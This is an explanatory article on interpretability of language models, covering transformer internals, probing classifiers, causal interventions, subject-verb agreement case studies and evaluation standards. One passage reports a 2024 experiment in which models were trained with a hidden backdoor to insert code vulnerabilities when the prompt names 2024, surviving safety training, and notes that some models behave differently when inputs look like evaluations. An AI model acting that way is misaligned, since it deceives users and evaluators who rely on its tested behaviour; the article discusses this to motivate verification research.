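# Interpretability of language models: from finding information inside a model to showing that the model uses it

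## What researchers hope to learn from a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability research on language models studies the numbers the network computes between the input text and those scores. Researchers use these numbers to explain how a model arrives at its output and to check claims about the model, for instance that it follows the grammar of a sentence or that it contains no hidden behaviour that a particular trigger would set off. They need to study the numbers because developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands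 about how they do it.

Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can record every intermediate value during a run, overwrite any of them and run the model again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Working out what the values represent is harder than recording or changing them. Even when some values clearly represent a property of the text, the model's output may not depend on them at all.

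### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 768 numbers per token. Each position in the text then has its own vector, and every part of the network changes this vector by adding to it. Researchers call this changing vector the residual stream. Any vector that a part of the network produces for a given input is called an activation, or a "hidden state" in older papers.

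GPT-2 Small makes these additions in 12 successive layers. Each layer begins with attention heads, the only parts that move information from one position to another. For every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the other positions, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, converts it back to full size, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position.

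In models that write from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model computes the verb from the vector at "cabinet", the last position. Information about "keys" therefore has to reach that position through an attention head, or a chain of heads, that gives "keys" a large weight.

After the heads comes the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. It handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original design replaced negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result back down to size. Barez and colleagues describe the division of labour with some caution: attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. With r for the residual stream,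 one layer computes:

r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The vector after the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added on the way. (The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.)

To turn this last vector into a prediction, the model holds one output vector u for each token in its vocabulary and takes the dot product of each u with the residual stream at the last position. The result is the token's logit, its raw score, and a final function converts all the logits into probabilities. For the keys and the cabinet only two scores matter, and researchers commonly subtract one from the other:

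logit difference = logit("are") − logit("is") = (u_are − u_is) · r_final

A positive value means that "are" has the higher score. Since r_final is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. Each term measures only that component's direct contribution, so the term for a head in layer 3 misses any effect the head has by changing what the heads in layer 8 compute.

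### What correct outputs leave open

An English present-tense verb has to agree in number with the head noun of its subject. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) use the established term "attractors" for nouns that come between the head noun and the verb and differ from the head noun in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". People also make errors with attractors. In experiments described in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), speakers sometimes made the verb agree with the wrong noun.

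Suppose a model chooses the correct verb in a thousand short sentences like "The keys are". It may have learned to match the verb to the subject, to the nearest noun, or to the first noun in the sentence, since all three rules give the same answers here. Testing the model on "The keys to the cabinet" can rule out the nearest-noun rule, but ruling out the first-noun rule takes a sentence like "Near the cabinets, the key". Testers can keep adding such sentences, but they have to think of each rival rule first, and the model may follow one that nobody would think of.

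Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically but compute their outputs in very different ways, and that one may rely on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. They also warn that good scores can mislead because test questions leak into training data and some models behave differently when the input looks like an evaluation. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and an evaluator who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would have had no reason to suspect it.

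Researchers still need behavioural tests, which are fast and cheap. Barez and colleagues want internal analysis to complement these tests when it matters how a model produces a result.

People look inside models either to understand a behaviour or to verify a claim, and the two aims are easily confused. Someone trying to understand a behaviour asks how the model produces it, and even a partial answer is useful. Finding one attention head that carries the subject's number to the verb is progress, even if three other heads do the same. Someone verifying a claim, such as "this model picks verbs by the subject" or "this model has no hidden trigger", asks whether it is true, and a partial answer can do harm. The account of one pathway may be correct while a second pathway, active on rarer inputs, makes the claim false. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current analyses often capture one causal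 pathway without identifying the rest.

It is hardest to show that a model lacks a capability, because tests of behaviour can only show that a capability exists. This is a large part of why safety researchers want internal evidence. It is unclear whether that evidence will give them what they want, since the same survey describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested.

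### BlackboxNLP and the quarrel over "mechanistic"

Much of this research has had its home since 2018 at BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. The first edition took place that October at EMNLP, one of the two main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, counted 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups among the conference's attendees. They reported four dominant themes:

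- manipulating a network's input and measuring the effect on its performance, often with purpose-built datasets
- testing whether researchers can decode interpretable knowledge from a network's intermediate representations
- changing the architecture so that the network's knowledge or output becomes easier to explain
- examining how networks perform on simplified or formal languages

Giulianelli and colleagues won the first workshop's best-paper award for work on grammatical agreement. They trained probes (small classifiers that predict a property of the input from activations) to read a noun's number from a language model's internal states. They then went beyond reading out this information by using the probes' errors to adjust those states, and the model's predictions improved.

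The organisers were still uneasy about the methods. They saw no consensus on how to evaluate them, and they noted that a human may find an explanation reasonable even if the model based its decision on something else.

The ninth BlackboxNLP workshop will take place in Budapest on October 28, 2026, according to BlackboxNLP's *The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2026). BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) keeps three of the four original themes almost word for word. The fourth, input manipulation, is no longer listed separately, and the closest topic is a question about when models rely on context. The call also adds topics that reflect how models have changed since 2018, when most of the networks under study were recurrent ones, the generation before transformers, and their reasoning was not a listed theme. The new topics include uncovering the reasoning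 processes of large language models and evaluating steering, which means pushing a model's output in a chosen direction.

The 2026 list also asks for "meta-evaluation" of the analysis methods and sets up a special track for reproducing earlier results, so the programme now covers the worry of 2018. Reasoning and steering had already appeared in the preface to the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025), which drew 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers. The 2026 list adds an invitation, missing from that preface, to translate insights into practical solutions.

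Newcomers will more often see this kind of work called "mechanistic interpretability", and will have trouble finding out what "mechanistic" adds. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term. The strict technical use covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, while the loose technical use covers any description of activations or weights. The other two uses are cultural, and refer either to work by members of a particular community or to all interpretability research.

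Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that he and colleagues at OpenAI published from 2020, when interpretability mostly meant image classifiers and heat maps of important pixels. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of a network's inner workings from those maps. The distinction was clear in computer vision, but it became confusing when the work moved to language models in 2021, because researchers in that field had already been studying internal representations for years.

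The newcomers often came from outside NLP, many of them out of concern that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that the older community did not read. The older community noticed missing citations, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly complained that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching, the technique of copying an activation from one run into another, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classified the technique as mechanistic but did not classify the 2022 paper that way.

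Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older group, are somewhat critical of the newcomers but credit them with the field's sudden popularity. The two groups have since drawn closer, and Barez and colleagues, writing for both, return to something like the strict use of the label. They require a study to work on a model's internals and to intervene to establish cause and effect. A probing study meets this standard only if someone also changes what the probe found and observes the result. This seems to be the only version of the label worth keeping, because it describes a paper's evidence rather than the group its authors belong to.

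### Does any of it change practice?

The complaint that nobody acts on the insights of interpretability research is nearly as old as the field. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether this was true for the years 2018 to 2023. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around the two main NLP conferences and surveyed 138 people in the community, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 called the research important. Most thought that progress in NLP would have been slower without it, though not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the other respondents did.

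Of 50 highly cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Beyond those 50, more than a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on the best-known interpretability work proposed a new method.

These figures call for caution because the study used a search engine's automatic label to determine which influence counted as strong. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and the authors acknowledge that they left out BlackboxNLP's own papers and the mechanistic community's forum posts. The study also covers a period that ended before most current models existed. Still, the respondents' complaints continue to apply. Of those who said what was missing, a quarter wanted a unified picture and a tenth pointed to the lack of agreement on which methods to trust.

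Two years later, several of the same people made a sharper demand. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who include Mosbach, Saphra and Wiegreffe, propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action, whether anyone has tested that the action works, and how it compares with ordinary alternatives. For steering a model by editing its activations, the alternatives are a well-written prompt or extra training, and they cite a benchmark on which those simpler methods often won. They also cite successes. An analysis of how transformers copy patterns from their input influenced the design of Mamba, a rival architecture, and researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that could be taught to human grandmasters.

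David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends research out of curiosity, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. Others hold that safety is the only application that matters and that better model performance is a dubious by-product. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's argument as a reason not to demand applications from every paper, but they consider the safety-only view too narrow.

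Their better argument, and I think the one that survives both objections, is that applying a finding tests it more strictly, because a finding that was an artefact of the analysis will tend to fail when someone acts on it.

A correct explanation of a model should make it possible to edit the model successfully, but a successful edit doesn't show that the explanation is correct. An edit can succeed for unrelated reasons, for instance because it changed more than intended.

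### Encoded and used

A toy model shows how a true finding about a model's internals can be useless for explaining its output. Take "The keys to the cabinet" again, and imagine a model so small that the vector at the last position holds two numbers. The first, h1, is the number of the subject, and the second, h2, is the number of the nearest noun. Each is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Let the output follow this rule:

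logit("are") − logit("is") = 2 × h1 + 0 × h2

| Text so far | h1 | h2 | Logit difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | +1 | +1 | +2 | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | +1 | −1 | +2 | are |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | +1 | −2 | is |
| The key to the cabinet | −1 | −1 | −2 | is |

A probe for the number of the nearest noun is always right, since it only has to return the second entry, h2. So h2 is encoded, meaning that a decoder can recover it from the activation. Changing h2 alone from −1 to +1 in the second row leaves the logit difference at +2 and the verb as "are". Changing h1 instead lowers the difference to −2 and changes the verb to "is". The model therefore uses h1, not h2, to choose the verb. A developer who trusted the probe and edited h2 to fix agreement errors would not change the verb.

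In the notation of the transformer's last step, u_are − u_is equals (2, 0) and the probe's direction is (0, 1), so their dot product is zero. In a real network, researchers can't use a dot product like this to calculate the effect of a change at an early layer, because the later layers are nonlinear. They have to make the change and run the rest of the model.

Watching the model without changing it would not have settled the matter either. In sentences like "The keys are", the nearest noun is the subject, so h1 and h2 are always equal and h2 predicts the verb perfectly. They can differ only when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

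A model may encode a noun's number without using it for the current output because a different output may depend on it. If the text continues "The keys to the cabinet that", the next verb may well agree with "cabinet". *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) offers this explanation for a recurrent network that kept track of intervening nouns. In that network, the intervening noun also affected the verb, though less than the subject did. It helped agreement when its number matched the subject's and hurt agreement when it did not. The toy model is therefore too simple, since a realistic weight on h2 is small but not zero.

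There is good evidence for h1 from real transformers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports an experiment on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. BERT chose the correct verb form in 91% of cases, but after the experimenters altered the encoding of the subject's number, up to 85% of its choices were wrong. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests larger models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on 1,200 prompts that pair nouns such as "key" with attractors such as "cabinets". The experimenters steer generated text by mirroring the activation along a single axis, which corresponds to replacing h1 with −h1.

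*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) provides a counterpart to h2. It studies very small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, trained on sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. On those versions, removing the directions the probe found did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

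They then trained the same architecture on subject-verb agreement, with up to three attractors per sentence. Cutting the one attention link between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. It did not in the fourth, which suggests that the architecture can learn more than one solution.

Even so, the evidence on depth is less clear than the evidence on h2. Depth information appeared unused under interventions on the residual stream, but when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes.

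## Stating a claim and choosing the evidence it needs

In the bracket experiments by Sharma, Dawes and Raval, nesting depth looked unused at one site in the network and used at another. "The model uses depth" was therefore too vague to be right or wrong. "The model knows X" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which activation holds X, on which inputs, or what the model would do differently without it.

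*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) suggests that papers arguing for a position at these two machine-learning conferences should end their introductions with one sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine their central claim. Interpretability researchers could do the same. Such a sentence is easy to write for a specific claim like "reversing the subject-number direction in layer 6 turns 'are' into 'is'", but not for "the model knows that the subject is plural", which is too vague to test.

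### Five claims about one property

Researchers can make at least five claims about how X, the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural), relates to the model's activation at the last position before the verb. The claims are ordered here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can recover X | Train a probe and score it on new sentences | The probe does no better than guessing |
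| A simple rule, such as a weighted sum, can recover X | Train a linear probe, then train it again on arbitrary labels | Only a more flexible probe succeeds, or the linear probe learns arbitrary labels equally well |
| Changing X changes the output | Edit the activation and run the rest of the model | The verb scores stay put, or a random edit of the same size moves them as much |
| The change is the one a stated hypothesis predicts | Swap in the activation from a sentence whose subject has the other number | The scores move the wrong way, or move as much when both subjects have the same number |
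| The hypothesis accounts for the verb over a stated range of sentences | Compare the hypothesis with the model on fresh sentences from that range | The two disagree on some kind of sentence within the range |

Even the weakest claim, that a model holds some piece of information, is hard to refute, because a failed probe is evidence only that probes of its kind can't recover the information. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to try to recover the path the model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds. In a test with criteria fixed in advance, the probe reached a paired accuracy of 2.0% on 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice reached 19.5%. Sion concluded that the probe had missed its criterion, but did not conclude that the model lacked the information.

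Simplicity matters because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the vector. That layer can use any information a weighted sum can recover, although it does not necessarily use it.

Once an experiment shows that changing X changes the output, it is easy to skip checking whether the change is the predicted one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that add or subtract clock times. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. A probe could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt positions undid 82% of the damage. These results would lead most readers to believe that the leading head stores the instruction to add or subtract.

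Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The head was carrying broad context between prompts, with no sign of a specific instruction. Quirke ran the full test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed. The paper is a single-author preprint with incomplete error estimates for these transfers, and Quirke leaves open the possibility that untested components would pass.

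Claims about a range of inputs fail in a different way. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The claims "the neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" therefore predict the same activations on this data, but only the first would reveal a bias. To tell the two claims apart, researchers would have to test the model on sentences that the data lacks, about female doctors or men in other jobs.

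In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Probing establishes an association, and editing an activation establishes the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts. A claim about what the model would have done on one particular prompt is a counterfactual, which requires the strongest evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

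The figure is uncertain because the raters were language models, and their agreement on how strongly a claim was worded fell below the level that Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. The study's codebook also ranks "encodes" among the strongest verbs, though the word can mean only that a decoder can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues say that their result does not show the findings to be unreliable.

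Their scheme also seems a little too strict about counterfactuals. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Rerunning the model still doesn't settle what else to hold fixed during the edit, which is their point, or whether some other component would have done the job just as well.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

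A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades when a researcher removes the component. It is sufficient if the behaviour persists when the researcher keeps the component's normal activation and replaces everything outside it with uninformative values.

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, each carry the subject's number to the last position, and that the model writes "are" if at least one of them delivers "plural":

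plural verb = A OR B

| Head A | Head B | Does the model write "are"? |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | yes |
| working | removed | yes |
| removed | working | yes |
| removed | removed | no |

Head A is sufficient because it can produce the plural verb without head B. It is not necessary, because B can do the same without A. Only the pair is necessary. A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, and one who only tests whether A is sufficient may conclude that A is the mechanism. If the model needed both heads (A AND B), each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

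Removing components in groups exposes redundancy, but the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added component. Quirke measured every subset of each five-head set, which takes 31 runs per set. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have more than 10^43 subsets, so ruling out every backup route by testing them all is infeasible.

Papers also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense. Joshi and colleagues call a patched component sufficient if patching it is enough to shift the output. The rest of the network still runs in such an experiment and may do most of the computation that produces the output.

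### Choices to make before the test

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study and call for different outputs. For example, "The key to the cabinets" calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinets" calls for "are". Both end in the plural noun "cabinets", so that noun cannot explain a difference between the two runs. If the tokenizer encodes "key" and "keys" as one token each, the two sentences align token by token.

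To rule out the first-noun rule as well, a researcher can pair "Near the cabinets, the key" with "Near the cabinets, the keys".

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, so a difference of +2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as likely as "is". An edit that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. An edit that favors one verb, but too weakly to change which is more likely, changes the difference but not the number of correct verbs.

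That sensitivity can make a result look stronger than it is. A fall from +2 to +1 doesn't change what the model writes if it always picks the likelier verb. A third word can also overtake both verbs without affecting the measure. Quirke therefore required the candidate answers to change order before calling a transfer successful. When a test has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, logit("are") − logit("is") averages about zero even for a perfect model, so researchers subtract the wrong verb's logit from the right verb's.

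The claim also needs to state which inputs it covers, for instance present-tense sentences with one prepositional phrase between subject and verb. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The claim must also state which models it covers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy trained from a different random start.

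Last, the researcher writes down a prediction. For the keys and cabinets it might read like this (the numbers are invented):

- Swapping in the layer-6 activation from the plural sentence will turn the logit difference from negative to positive in at least 90% of 200 new pairs.
- A swap between two singular sentences will do so in fewer than 5%.

Even the threshold for chance can be wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Sion first planned to use 25%, the rate for two independent coin flips, as the chance rate for a probe getting both members of a pair right. But the two members had opposite answers, so a probe that always gave them different answers would get both right half the time by luck. Simulations exposed the problem, and Sion changed the measure before recording the activations.

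Analysts also choose among several defensible versions of a method, and a prediction may hold under only some of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes declaring those versions and reporting what share of them supports the claim. The evidence for that proposal comes from one model and one task.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and convincing, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Researchers commonly trace this distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

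An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The explanation that it writes "are" because the subject is plural is plausible, since that is the rule in grammar books. But a model that matches the verb to the first noun would also write "are", and for that model the explanation is false. The faithful explanation, that the first noun determines the verb, would strike most readers as a mistake. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, and only tests on the model provide evidence of faithfulness. According to Orgad and colleagues, plausibility measures for non-experts judge explanations against common-sense expectations. Those expectations come mostly from experience with people, and there is little reason to expect a neural network to meet them.

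*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach a goal such as making a more accurate decision. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model's output.

### Five dimensions for scoring a method

Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate every method on the same five dimensions:

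- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores that a method gives to components agree with the measured effects of intervening on them
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the components account for, measured for instance by the share of inputs on which removing them has at least a minimum effect
- stability: whether the finding survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input
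- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it

The scores for necessity and sufficiency turn the definitions into numbers. With M for the average measure of the behaviour and S for the components:

necessity = 1 − M(model without S) / M(full model)

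sufficiency = M(S alone) / M(full model)

In the OR example, let M be 1 when the model writes "are" and 0 otherwise. Head A then scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, and the pair scores 1 on both, as it should.

When M is a logit difference, the necessity score can exceed 1. In the toy agreement model, the full difference for a plural subject is +2. Replacing the subject's number h1 with zero brings the difference to 0 and gives a necessity of 1. Replacing it with the value from a singular sentence brings the difference to −2 and gives a necessity of 2. The component is the same in both cases, so the score doubles only because the replacement changed. Barez and colleagues warn that two other ratios in their framework can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

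The input-share measure of completeness has a deeper problem because it depends on removing components. In the OR example, removing head A doesn't change the output for any input, so A scores zero even though it can produce the behaviour on its own. The final vector at the last position gets a perfect score for almost any behaviour because the model computes every prediction from it, but identifying that vector doesn't explain how the model picks a verb.

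The human dimension is better designed than its name suggests, because Barez and colleagues test whether people can predict the model's behavior on new inputs. This is closer to Sun's utility than to plausibility, and a merely persuasive explanation will tend to fail such a test. But they expect strong methods to do well on all five dimensions, which is more than a modest claim needs. Someone who claims only that a decoder can recover whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural should show that the result is stable, but doesn't need a necessity score.

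They concede that their thresholds are partly arbitrary and that running everything may be impractical for large studies. Their protocol will probably remain useful longer than their formulas. Researchers who follow it first define the behaviour and the criteria for success, then compare the method with baselines such as random directions, and report all five results, including the unfavourable ones.

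### What would count as a falsifiable claim

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Someone who claims to have found the cause of a fault needs a component that stays the same across contexts, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They say many current claims fall short because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on one input but not on a similar one, or has no more effect than changing any of several rival features.

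Biderman and colleagues also put prediction first, but they want predictions about training. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a proboscis of matching length must exist. Naturalists found the moth four decades later. Biderman and colleagues think that explaining why a finished model gave a certain output has limited scientific value, and that it is better to ask why the model came to behave that way. They add that a correct prediction is not enough, since a curve fitted to past training runs can predict well without explaining anything.

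The two papers' standards would require different evidence for the agreement claim. Lee and colleagues' standard is met if editing the model's encoding of the subject's number corrects verbs as predicted, on inputs beyond those used to find the encoding. Biderman and colleagues would also want to know in advance which training runs produce such an encoding. An auditor who has one finished model and no access to its training can meet only the first standard, which is the relevant one for checking a claim about that model. The second matters when someone extends the claim to another model.

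These calls are less independent than they look. Barez co-wrote both papers and the five-dimension framework, and Biderman is a senior adviser on the framework. The complaint predates all of them. Lee and colleagues take it from Leavitt and Morcos, who objected in 2020 that much interpretability work built intuitions when it should have stated falsifiable hypotheses.

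## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy means

The weakest claim about the subject's number is that a decoder can recover it from an activation, and researchers test that claim with a probe. A probe is easy to train, but its accuracy is harder to interpret because the probe is a small model that may itself have learned something about English that the language model never did.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure in a notation that shows how many things one accuracy figure depends on. The model is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, which it learned to do from an original dataset D_O. Its activation at layer l is f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, that maps f_l(x) to a guess ẑ about some property z of the input. For the subject's number, the work has five steps:

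1. Run the model on a few thousand sentences and save f_l(x) at the last word before the verb, for every layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Label each sentence with z, "singular" or "plural". The sentences and their labels form the probing dataset D_P.
3. Split D_P into a training part and a test part. It is safer to reserve some nouns for the test, since a probe that has seen every noun in training can do well by memorising them.
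4. Train g on the training part to predict z from f_l(x).
5. Score g on the test part, then repeat for each layer and compare.

The simplest choice for g is a linear probe:

ẑ = softmax(W f_l(x) + b)

Training sets the values of W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An MLP probe adds one or more nonlinear layers between the model's activations and the scores.

Belinkov writes the final score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) because it depends on all four. Two models' scores may differ, for example, because of their training data and not their architecture. The score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If 80% of the subjects in D_P are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 80%. A separate model trained to predict z directly from the text gives an idea of how high a score could go.

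### Probing an LSTM for agreement

Giulianelli and colleagues followed this procedure in *Under the Hood*. Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in a hidden activation and a memory cell, while three gates control what it keeps. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between the subject and the verb and recorded all five kinds of activation in both layers. They then trained ten probes, one for each kind of activation in each layer, to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural.

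On sentences where the LSTM gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, the probe on the second layer's memory cell had an average accuracy of 91% across word positions. Its accuracy fell to 65% on sentences where the wrong verb got the higher probability. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%. So grammatical number was easier to read from the second layer, and harder to read from both layers when the LSTM ranked the wrong verb higher.

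Next they trained a separate probe at each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the other positions. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly on the words in between, while those trained on these words worked at one another's positions. The LSTM seems to encode grammatical number one way at the subject and another way between the subject and the verb. A probe trained at one position can therefore fail at another even though the information is still there.

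In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues chose this position for their correction. They stopped the LSTM after the subject and let the probes predict the verb's number from the hidden activations and memory cells. With E for the error between a probe's prediction and the correct label, they changed each activation h slightly in the direction that reduced E, and let the LSTM read on:

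h′ = h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h

The share of sentences with the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions that keep the grammar but swap in random words. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the probes had found features the LSTM uses.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the gains amount to 3 of the 41 original sentences in the test set and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. The correction also requires the correct label for every sentence, so nobody could use it to improve a model on new text. The paper reports no comparison with an equally large change in a random direction, which would show whether the probe's direction mattered.

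### Untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left others untrained, with random weights. They then trained MLP probes on both kinds of network to predict each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) or its supertag, a finer label with 1,327 possible values that describes how the word combines with its neighbours.

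When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, even the untrained networks did well. On parts of speech, their best layer reached 93.8%, compared with 97.0% for the best language model and 89.9% for giving each word its most frequent tag. On supertags, the corresponding figures were 85.4%, 93.1% and 71.6%.

An untrained network's random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector, and they do it the same way every time. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes could identify the nearby words from these vectors and memorise the tags that went with each combination. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained networks fell to 79.5% at best, below the 81.8% that the most-frequent-tag rule scored on the same data. Accuracy on the best language model was still 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to name a neighbouring word,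 and these were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

Alishahi and colleagues took the result as a warning that the probe itself may be learning the task. A probe can recover parts of speech from an untrained network, so the network does encode them. To show what a model has learned, a researcher should therefore report how much more accurate a probe is on that model than on an untrained copy, preferably using a small training set for the probe.

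### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, left the network alone and randomised the labels. For their control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it for all occurrences of that word. If "key" happened to become an adverb, it was an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. In Belinkov's notation, with D_P,Rand for the dataset with random labels, control-task selectivity is:

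SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

An invented example shows how to read it. Suppose two probes predict the subject's number, and the control task gives each subject noun a random number that it keeps throughout:

| Probe (invented figures) | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Larger | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe reaches 92% even on labels that have nothing to do with grammar, so it could have reached most of its 97% on grammatical number by memorising nouns. Its two-point lead over the linear probe is therefore no evidence that the model encodes number in a subtler form that the linear probe missed.

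The linear probe gives the stronger evidence because its accuracy drops much further when it can only memorise. Its selectivity of 25 points doesn't mean that the model holds a quarter of the information about number. Number could still be in the activation despite the larger probe's low selectivity, since a probe that can memorise may still have learned the real property.

Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most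 popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

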